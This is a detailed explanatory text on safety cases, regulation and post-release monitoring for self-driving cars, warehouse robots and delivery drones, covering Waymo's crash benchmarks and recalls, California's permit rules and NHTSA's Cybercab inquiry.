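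Waymo described its method for building a safety case in a 2023 paper. The method sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or the running of the service, and Waymo revises the case as the software and the fleet change. Waymo has also published the kinds of criteria it uses to approve a software release. Its published crash data and scenario tests provide some of the evidence, but outsiders can't trace a particular claim to the results that support it for a particular software version.

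Wagner and Carlan, who worked at the consultancy Edge Case Research, published the first nine levels of a safety case template for other developers. Its top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough for its operating conditions. The supporting claims are that the organisation is trustworthy, that it engineered and tested the system rigorously, and that it deals with hazards that emerge in operation. They shared the template because they consider safety a condition of deployment, not a competitive advantage.

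Published outlines of safety cases let outsiders look for missing topics, but not judge whether the evidence is strong enough. After a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in April 2026, for example, nobody outside the company could tell whether its safety case lacked a claim about floods or had one with weak support. Companies generally withhold their pass marks, failed tests, lists of known weaknesses and reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They do this for both commercial and legal reasons. Borg and colleagues found that industry partners were highly reluctant to have their names on anything that could suggest liability, even for a system that runs only in a simulator. The team had to remove most of the information about which partner had done what.

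### Models that turn instructions into driving

Vision-language-action models take camera images and written or spoken instructions and produce driving actions. A passenger could tell a car that uses one to reverse while a child is behind it. Existing methods look for hazards in the car and its surroundings, but with these models an instruction can also create a hazard.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, extended the usual hazard analysis for SimLingo, a research model of this type that drives in a simulator using a camera. For each of nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, they worked out how a dangerous instruction could cause harm. They also listed safe instructions and their expected results, which an ordinary hazard analysis leaves out. The safety case then has to claim both that the car rejects dangerous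 instructions and that it accepts safe ones, because a car that ignored its passenger completely would satisfy the first claim.

An instruction to overtake is reasonable on an empty road and deadly with a lorry approaching. To reject it, the model has to detect the lorry, so a single missed detection can make the car both accept the instruction and carry it out. The claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions therefore depends on the claim that it detects traffic reliably, and a safety case that presents them as two separate protections overstates the car's safety. An emergency brake that does not use the model would support the case better.

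Testing is also harder, because people can phrase an instruction in endless ways. To show with 95% confidence that the car wrongly accepts fewer than 1% of dangerous instructions, testers need about 300 different attempts without a failure in each of the nine situations, or 2,700 in total. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of phrases tested. Yu and colleagues present a partial safety case that sets out the structure of the argument, and they plan to add patterns for ambiguous and hostile instructions.

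Lee and colleagues also point out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. A car maker whose safety case relies on such a model therefore has to keep using the same version.

### A guided vehicle in a plant

The safety case for an automated guided vehicle can often leave out the trained model. If a certified laser scanner stops the vehicle regardless of the model's output, the main claims are about the scanner, the size of its protective zone, the brakes and the floor. The case also needs a claim that the model cannot override the scanner, with wiring diagrams and tests as evidence.

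The argument changes if the model can relax that protection. For example, a plant may want its vehicles to keep moving past workers who wave them on, as a forklift driver would. The dangerous error is then detecting a wave that nobody made. The developers could argue that this function is safe with two claims that need different evidence.

One claim in a safety case may be that the error rate is below a fixed target, such as one falsely detected wave in 10,000 encounters. Supporting this claim at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without an error, and at 99.99% confidence about 92,000. The encounters must be new to the model and representative of the plant, including its gloves, its lighting and the gestures that workers make to each other.

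The other claim is that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the developers have taken every further measure whose benefit justifies its cost. If requiring the wave in three successive images would halve the errors at almost no cost, they should add that rule even if the model already meets its target. Neither claim can replace the other, because a model that is as good as current technology allows may still let the robot pass too many workers who did not wave, in which case the plant should keep the scanner in charge.

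The context of a plant's safety case also changes whenever someone moves a rack or edits a route. In the 2019 accident with the pallet of tile, someone opened a closed area to the vehicle while an employee was working there. If the case had listed the closed area as context, and the site's procedures had required checking the case before any edit, the person making the edit would have seen which claim would no longer hold.

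### Common faults

**Evidence from other conditions.** The stop-sign example is for a car on British roads, but its images come from Germany and from a different camera. Hawkins addresses both differences by noting that the cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution, and that the team removed signs that do not exist in Britain. The listed checks leave out the position of the signs. Most signs stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain, so a model that had learned where to expect them could do worse in Britain, and only British images would reveal this. Starship's count of successful crossings at the Tallinn junction had the same weakness because it mixed day and night.

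**Unstated assumptions.** SMIRK's camera software examines an object only after the radar has reported it, so the safety argument depends on the radar detecting every pedestrian. This is easy in the simulator, where all virtual people have the same radar signature. On a real road, radar can have trouble picking out someone who walks straight across. Borg and colleagues discuss the simplified radar as a limitation of their study, but the only assumption listed in the argument is the one about the hazard analysis. A reviewer who read only the argument would miss its dependence on the radar. One way to find such gaps is to ask of each claim what could make it false even if all its evidence were true.

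SMIRK's target of finding the pedestrian in 93% of images came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team then justified it partly through tests of the complete system. But the model in those tests found pedestrians in far more than 93% of the images that contained one, so the tests can't show that 93% would be enough. The argument is circular because it uses the test results to support the target and the target to support the claim that the system is safe. The team could have tested the target by deliberately making the detector worse until it found pedestrians in only 93% of those images, then counting the collisions.

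## Checking the safety case: reviewers, regulators and the law

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the machine, so someone else has to look for faults in the case, such as a colleague from another department, an auditor hired by the company or a government official. US federal law does not require this review before release, but California, the European Union and others do for at least some machines.

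### How to review a safety case

The claim that the dock robot stops before it touches a person standing in its way rests on measured stopping distances and the scanner's certificate.

A reviewer starts by comparing the test conditions with the operating conditions. Suppose the developers measured stopping distances on a level floor, where the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, but the dock has a ramp with a 4% slope. Going down the ramp, gravity reduces the braking to about 0.6 metres per second squared. From 1.5 metres per second, the robot then needs 2.3 metres to stop instead of 1.6, including its response time. A protective zone 2.3 metres long would leave no margin for measuring error, reflections and feet, so the level-floor measurements, though correct, do not support the safety claim for the ramp.

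The reviewer then lists reasons why each claim could be false, which safety engineers call defeaters. A defeater can attack the claim, the evidence or the link between them:

- **The claim:** a log shows that the robot pushed a box that stood where a person might stand.
- **The evidence:** the testers measured the stopping distances with an older version of the brake software.
- **The link:** the certificate is genuine, but it covers how rarely the scanner breaks down, not whether the installer drew the zone correctly.

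The developers answer each defeater with new evidence, a narrower claim or a design change. Any they cannot answer stay in the document so that whoever approves the release knows about them. SMIRK's safety case, for example, needed the entry "the anomaly detector rejects road workers".

The reviewer also judges how much confidence to place in the whole argument. If the main claim needs four supporting claims and the reviewer is 95% confident in each, the confidence that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81%, if the doubts are unrelated. With ten such claims it is 60%. These numbers are judgements, so they are most useful for deciding where to work next. If the reviewer is only 70% confident in one of the four claims, raising that to 95% lifts the total from 60% to 81%, while raising one of the others from 95% to 99% lifts it only to about 63%.

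Next, the reviewer repeats some of the tests and chooses which ones, because a developer might offer the easiest. If 5% of the reported results are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer should also ask for the failed tests, because a developer could repeat a test until the software passes and report only that result. Software with a 10% chance of passing a test by luck has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

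Finally, the reviewer's independence needs checking. Developers usually pay their assessors, much as companies pay their financial auditors. It helps to know who chose the reviewer, who can end the contract, and whether the reviewer may publish an unwelcome finding. The consultancy where Wagner and Carlan worked supported developers of automated trucks and cars and also assessed defence systems. This mix is normal, but a firm that supported and assessed the same customer would be checking its own work. Lee and colleagues propose separate roles for the developers who build a safety case, the government body or accredited company that validates it, and a registry that keeps each validated version so that overseers can trace later changes.

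### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, published a well-known criticism of safety cases in 2011. She argued that confirmation bias leads people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and to give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. In her view, safety engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

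Her main example was a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the accident, should have dealt with that danger, but the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports properly.

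Defenders of safety cases reply that better practice can prevent this. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the danger. Listing defeaters explicitly puts Leveson's question into the document. This can still fail if developers list only the doubts they can easily answer, so people from outside the project should write the list.

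Independent assessors are another safeguard, although the Nimrod aircraft's safety case was flawed despite having one. An assessor needs enough time to read the evidence, access to the engineers and the power to refuse approval.

Wagner and Carlan add safety performance indicators, measurements that are each attached to a claim and show when it may be false. Some, such as crashes and near misses, measure harm directly, while others, such as the rate of perception failures, give earlier warning. If a developer claims that a car confirms every pedestrian before they are 49 metres away, an indicator could be the share of pedestrians it confirms later than that. The car's log will not include pedestrians it never detected, so the measurement needs a second source, such as people reviewing samples of the video. Wagner and Carlan also note that confidence in the indicators is low at launch because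 there is little data.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. The Nimrod review shows that a bad one can create false confidence, which is a reason to spend as much effort looking for flaws in the case as writing it.

### What outside auditors have checked

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months. For the safety case programme, the auditors read Waymo's policies on how staff write claims, find evidence and manage the process, and interviewed employees to check that they followed the policies. They also compared the programme with guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and with ISO 15026-2, which sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of safety cases. For the remote assistance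 programme, they examined training and working practices and visited the site for several days. Waymo (2024) had announced an earlier TÜV SÜD review of how the company works with police and fire crews.

Waymo reported that it met every standard. Its announcement doesn't include an audit report, a list of weaknesses, the number of claims the auditors traced to supporting evidence, or the terms on which Waymo hired TÜV SÜD.

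An audit like this can confirm that each claim has evidence behind it and that staff follow the company's rules, but it does not test whether the car detects people. Waymo said in its announcement that its cars do not rely solely on remote staff's answers, yet about two months later the Austin car drove past a school bus after an agent gave a wrong answer. The audit may still have been accurate about the training and procedures.

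In the 2024 announcement, Waymo's head of safety best practices said the company had spent years informing the industry's best practices, so Waymo has some influence over the guidance its auditors use. Companies commonly help to write standards, and their engineers often know the subject best, but a reviewer should also use a standard with authors from outside the industry.

In June, Waymo (2025) published the twelve criteria it uses to decide whether its system is ready for release, and described who makes the decision.

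### Who approves a self-driving car

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). NHTSA checks compliance afterwards, and can seek a recall of a vehicle with a safety defect even if it meets every standard. For nearly a decade the agency has encouraged developers of automated vehicles to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. It does not approve or comment on them, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

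California requires much more. Under rules that took effect in stages from 28 April 2026, a manufacturer needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for each of three phases: testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial service. The manufacturer also needs a safety case. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to show that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover functional safety, the safety of the intended functionality, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. For driverless cars, it must also include the average and longest delays in communication with remote staff.

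The California DMV does its own evaluation of the safety case and may consult outside experts. It receives only a description of the case because, after comments from the industry, it decided that manufacturers should explain how their evidence supports the case instead of submitting all the evidence, which its *Final Statement of Reasons* calls potentially "highly technical and voluminous". It also prescribes no single standard, so manufacturers state which ones they used. Reviewers can look for missing hazards and weak arguments in the description, but they have to use their power to request more information if they want to repeat a test or find a wrong number.

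The rules also require ordinary cars to drive 50,000 test miles in each of the two testing phases, and heavy trucks 500,000. If a car completes both phases without injuring anyone, the 100,000 miles rule out only injury rates above about 30 per million miles, at 95% confidence. That is 39 times the human rate of 0.77, so the mileage is enough to expose a very unsafe system but too little to show that a system is safe. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 25,000 more miles and an updated case from a manufacturer that wants to widen its operating conditions.

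The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so the decision rests on the department's judgement. They define an "imminent hazard" as a condition likely to cause severe injury before an investigation can finish. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the department used that ground to ban Waymo from the state's freeways in November. Robotaxi companies also need approval from the state's utilities commission. After the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to San Diego, Sacramento and other places in November 2025, Waymo had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The Teamsters union is challenging the truck rules in court, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

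In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a human in control. The government's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or to withhold safety information. It leaves the details of the evidence to later regulations, and the government has planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, under the government's code of practice for trials, developers should write a safety case and publish a shortened version.

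A United Nations expert group approved the text of a general regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. The regulation makes a safety case part of the approval process, along with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reporting after release. Many countries outside North America approve vehicles under UN regulations, and each decides whether to apply a new one.

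In the EU, manufacturers need type approval from a national authority before they can sell a vehicle, as Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* explains. For fully automated vehicles, EU rules adopted in 2022 added an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of its safety concept and tests by the authority. The rules limited approvals to small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year.

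China divides the approval of self-driving vehicles between national and local governments. The industry ministry approves vehicle models, and in December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 cars, with limits on their speed and the roads they can use. Cities license robotaxi services. Companies in the national pilot programme have to submit a plan for testing and safety assessment.

| Place | Approval before release | Safety case | Reader |
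|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | None; the manufacturer certifies | Not required | Nobody, unless NHTSA investigates |
| California | DMV permits; utilities commission for robotaxis | Required, as a description | DMV staff and outside experts |
| United Kingdom | Transport secretary, under the 2024 Act | Expected for trials; later regulations will settle the rest | Government vehicle agencies; the public for the shortened trial version |
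| Countries applying the new UN regulation | National approval authority | Required | The authority and its testing company |
| European Union | National approval authority | Safety concept and management audit | The authority and its testing company |
| China | Industry ministry; cities for services | Testing and safety assessment | Ministry experts and local officials |

### How NHTSA is examining the Cybercab

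On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that the car met all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far Tesla's certification depended on deciding that some standards do not apply to a car without a driver.

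A week later NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests to answer under oath. Two of them match steps in a safety case review. The agency asked how the car meets the brake standard, which requires a foot control for the service brakes. The car has no pedal, which appears to directly contradict the claim that it complies. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them. If so, the evidence would describe a different vehicle from the one on the road, and removing required safety equipment may itself be illegal, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026).

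NHTSA also asked why Tesla had no exemption. The agency can exempt vehicles that do not meet a standard, up to 2,500 a year for each manufacturer. Zoox certified its own robotaxi, which has no manual controls, in 2022 and changed course after about two years of dispute with the agency, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox received a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards in July 2026, and had to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles fully complied.

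Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply, and NHTSA moved the deadline from 30 September to 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company then filed its answers and claimed that all of them were confidential. Outsiders can therefore read only NHTSA's questions. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reported that NHTSA's chief counsel can require a public version and that the agency had not found that the car broke any standard. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla had also claimed complete confidentiality for a reply in the low-visibility investigation.

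The fine for an incomplete answer is $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million. A single violation would take more than 13 years to reach that limit, so prosecution for a false statement is probably the stronger deterrent.

Critics doubt that Tesla can win the legal argument. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Reuters that no reasonable interpretation would allow the Cybercab to comply, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. But a foot pedal is of little use in a car with no driver, and NHTSA is rewriting the brake standard for such vehicles. NHTSA says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes. The disputed rules concern controls, mirrors and warning lights, so a car could satisfy all of them and still fail to detect a pedestrian. NHTSA would have to address that failure under its defect powers.

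### Warehouse robots

For most machines sold in the EU, the manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles a technical file and applies the CE mark without an outside check. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, requires an outside check by an approved testing organisation for a short list of products. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and such systems built into a larger machine.

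This rule does not apply to a trained model that only chooses the route while a certified laser scanner stops the robot, because the model then performs no safety function. The rule may apply if the robot stops because the model detects a person, and the testing organisation would then examine the file. Designers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep using the scanner to stop the robot.

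It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before its release. A narrow reading excludes it because its behaviour no longer changes, while a broad reading includes it because its behaviour came from data. Even under the narrow reading, manufacturers may still be unable to assess devices for detecting people themselves. These devices are on a second list, for which self-assessment is allowed only if the manufacturer follows harmonised European standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and standards for trained models in safety functions are still in development. A reviewer should ask which reading the manufacturer adopted and why.

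The United States has no approval system for warehouse robots. OSHA has no standard specifically for them, so it relies on its general machine-guarding rules, its forklift rules, and each employer's duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Voluntary standards, such as R15.08 for mobile robots, help establish which hazards the industry recognises. Officials may not read a robot's risk assessment until an inspector arrives after an injury. Customers can partly make up for this by requiring the risk assessment, stopping-distance tests and scanner settings as a condition of purchase.

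### Delivery robots and drones

American states that allow pavement robots generally limit their weight and speed, and many require insurance. These rules mostly don't address how often a robot misreads a traffic signal. Some cities also require permits. San Francisco's 2017 scheme allowed only testing, with at most three robots per company and a human operator within 30 feet (9 metres). An operator that close could stop a robot from entering a crossing on a red light, but could not supervise a fleet of thousands.

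Drones face stricter checks because they fall under aviation law. In the United States, a company that delivers parcels for payment beyond the pilot's sight has needed an air carrier certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and approval for its aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing much of this with a system in which manufacturers declare that their drones meet standards accepted by the agency. This would be closer to how the United States regulates cars.

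In the EU, most drone delivery flights need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The usual method assigns one of six assurance levels based on the drone's size and speed, the number of people under its route and the chance of meeting other aircraft. At the lower levels, the operator can simply declare that it meets many of the safety objectives. At the higher levels, it must supply evidence, and for some objectives an outside organisation must check it. Because the national aviation authority reads the assessment before the flights begin, it is the nearest thing to a compulsory safety case for a small machine. A careful reviewer would ask whether a single false height reading could stop the motors in flight, as happened to Amazon's drones in Oregon.

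## Watching the fleet after release

Tests before release cannot measure how often a machine will kill or seriously injure someone, so its operator has to keep measuring after it starts operating in public. These measurements also show whether the predictions in the safety case were right.

### What an operator should track

Serious crashes are too rare to give early warning, so an operator also needs to track the events that come before them and any changes in the surroundings that could make old test results irrelevant.

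| What to track | Why | Examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | They measure actual harm | Injury crashes per million miles; injuries per thousand crossings for a delivery robot | Rare, severe kinds of crash, until one happens |
| Near misses | They are more common than crashes | Hard braking for a pedestrian; a warehouse robot that stops with a worker already close | People the sensors never detected |
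| Remote interventions | They show what the software can't resolve, and where staff make mistakes | Share of agents' answers that a second agent finds wrong | Cases in which the machine is wrong but never asks |
| Rule violations | Other people rely on the machine to obey | Passing a stopped school bus; crossing on a red light | Violations that nobody films |
| Drift in operating conditions | The test data may no longer match the work | More night trips; a new rack layout | Conditions that the logs do not record |

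Some of these measures are easy to misread. A fleet may request help from remote staff less often because its software has improved, or because the software has become confident in wrong answers. Reviewing a random sample of situations in which the cars did not request help can show which happened.

Drift can also change a crash rate when the software has not changed. Waymo reports 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. If it moved half of its Phoenix driving to Los Angeles, the combined rate for those miles would rise to 0.71. Operators should therefore compare results within each city, and separately for day and night.

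Raw accident counts are misleading when a fleet is growing. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but its crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Crash reporting in the United States

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with Level 2 automation or higher. For Level 4 vehicles, companies must report a crash if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of it. Early versions of the order covered almost any physical contact. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the threshold closer to the one at which human drivers must call the police, so a drop in reports after that date does not by itself show that the cars improved.

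Researchers have to combine records of the same incident before they can use the data, because companies file updates and two companies often report the same crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. In one of them, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

The Standing General Order has two larger gaps. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. They also don't have to report a violation that ends without a crash. NHTSA learned of the child hit in Santa Monica through a report under the order, but it opened its first school-bus investigation because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

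### Waymo against a human benchmark

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles without a human driver in the vehicle. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

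| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are few enough for chance to matter. Allowing for random variation, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

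Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates.
2. They keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets and exclude freeways.
3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.
4. For injury crashes, they add an estimate of those that nobody reported to the police.

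NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Correcting for this by dividing by 0.68 raises the benchmark by 47%, from about 2.56 to 3.77 crashes per million miles. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

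The benchmark is almost five times the national rate of 0.77 injuries per million miles that RAND used. It adds unreported crashes, counts each vehicle involved in an injury crash, and leaves out freeways. San Francisco's benchmark is 6.71, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, so San Francisco contributes more than half of the expected injury crashes from 30% of the miles. If San Francisco's benchmark were half as high, the overall reduction would be about 75%.

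Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 183, were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. The reduction for this type was 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, used a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, who work at or with the IIHS, read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. At least two of the three had to agree. They found that 22% of 736 crashes met or might have met that standard.

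Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. With only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 60% and 76%.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes.

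In San Francisco, Waymo's own data show a 90% reduction in injury crashes. This is not directly comparable with the 35% figure, which includes crashes without injuries. The IIHS also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets it uses. For injury crashes in all four cities together, the IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

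The IIHS result has its own weaknesses. Companies wrote the crash descriptions, the data end in 2024, and the software has changed since then. Reading every description by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparing types of crash

Most companies publish no mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead examines whether automated vehicles have the same kinds of crashes as human drivers. Jang used a language model to sort 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes.

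Under every definition of a reportable crash, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and for single-vehicle crashes it was 0.19 to 0.56 times. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 12% as often as they were hit from behind. This fits the IIHS finding that Waymo's rate of rear-ending others was 91% lower than that of human drivers, while its rate of being rear-ended was only 40% lower. Crash shares don't show whether automated vehicles crash less often, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often in every category would have the same shares.

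The study also documents three pitfalls in the federal data. One is that companies record the driver type of a driverless car differently. Waymo enters "None", while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects only "None" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

**Tows** are a poor sign of how bad a crash was, because companies tow an automated vehicle that cannot resume driving even if it has little damage. Only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed one in 159. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, automated vehicles appear to have ten times the human share of backing crashes. The difference disappears if only tows of the other vehicle count.

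The third pitfall is that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. A car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure, so its crashes look milder. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap in injury share between driverless and human crashes. Empty cars must also lower Waymo's injury-crash rate somewhat. They probably do not explain most of its advantage, because Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments is also 82%, and those depend much less on whether anyone is in the back seat.

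### What other companies publish

Tesla publishes the distance its customers drive with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for each collision. It counts a collision if the system was active within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds, and in the visibility investigation Tesla told the agency that it could not identify some crashes consistently. A human supervises the system and prevents some crashes, so the figure measures the driver and the software together. Customers also choose when to switch the system on, and may drive themselves where the road is difficult. In a driverless fleet, no customer makes that choice, so comparing Tesla's figure with Waymo's would not show which software drives better.

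Other robotaxi companies report crashes but not enough mileage data, so the IIHS could not calculate crash rates from the 50 police-reportable crashes it counted for Cruise and the 10 for Zoox.

California collects more data. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles there in the year to 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Nearly half of those miles were driverless, according to the California State Assembly. The companies must also report when a safety driver takes control, but the takeover rate is a poor way to rank them, because a company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more takeovers than a careless one.

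### The school-bus recall

In 2025, Waymo's cars began passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal throughout the United States. Waymo traced the problem to a change in how its software predicts what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known trouble. After the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. This account comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

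Waymo's own monitoring found the first such event on 22 September. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo car drove around a school bus in Atlanta. On 30 October Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, listing 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions.

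Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses illegally in Austin, where the school district, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 violations by 20 November. The district asked Waymo not to drive from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but the company refused. Waymo received a 20th citation on 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). That month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations occurred after the test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January the total was 24.

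On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Waymo said it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

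The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so a majority of violations after the fix does not mean that they became more frequent. Austin's counts are more informative. The district recorded 19 violations in the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, and five more by 12 January, or about 1.1 a week if we leave out about three weeks of holidays. With so few events, chance could easily explain the drop.

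The fix probably addressed only one of several causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the faulty release, but Austin had counted 19 violations. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), and the release cannot have caused any that happened before August. In Austin on 12 January, the cause was the remote agent's wrong answer about the bus. Four human drivers had already passed the bus by the time the agent answered, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

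### The freeway recalls

Waymo's cars have twice gone back into freeway construction zones after the company acted to keep them out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 20 April | Waymo begins reviewing the events, and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its operation handles closures |
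| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| From 1 October | Eleven cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating conditions to reduce the cars' exposure to closures |
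| 9 November | Three of the eleven entries happen on this day |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, of about 4,500 vehicles, with the remedy still in development |

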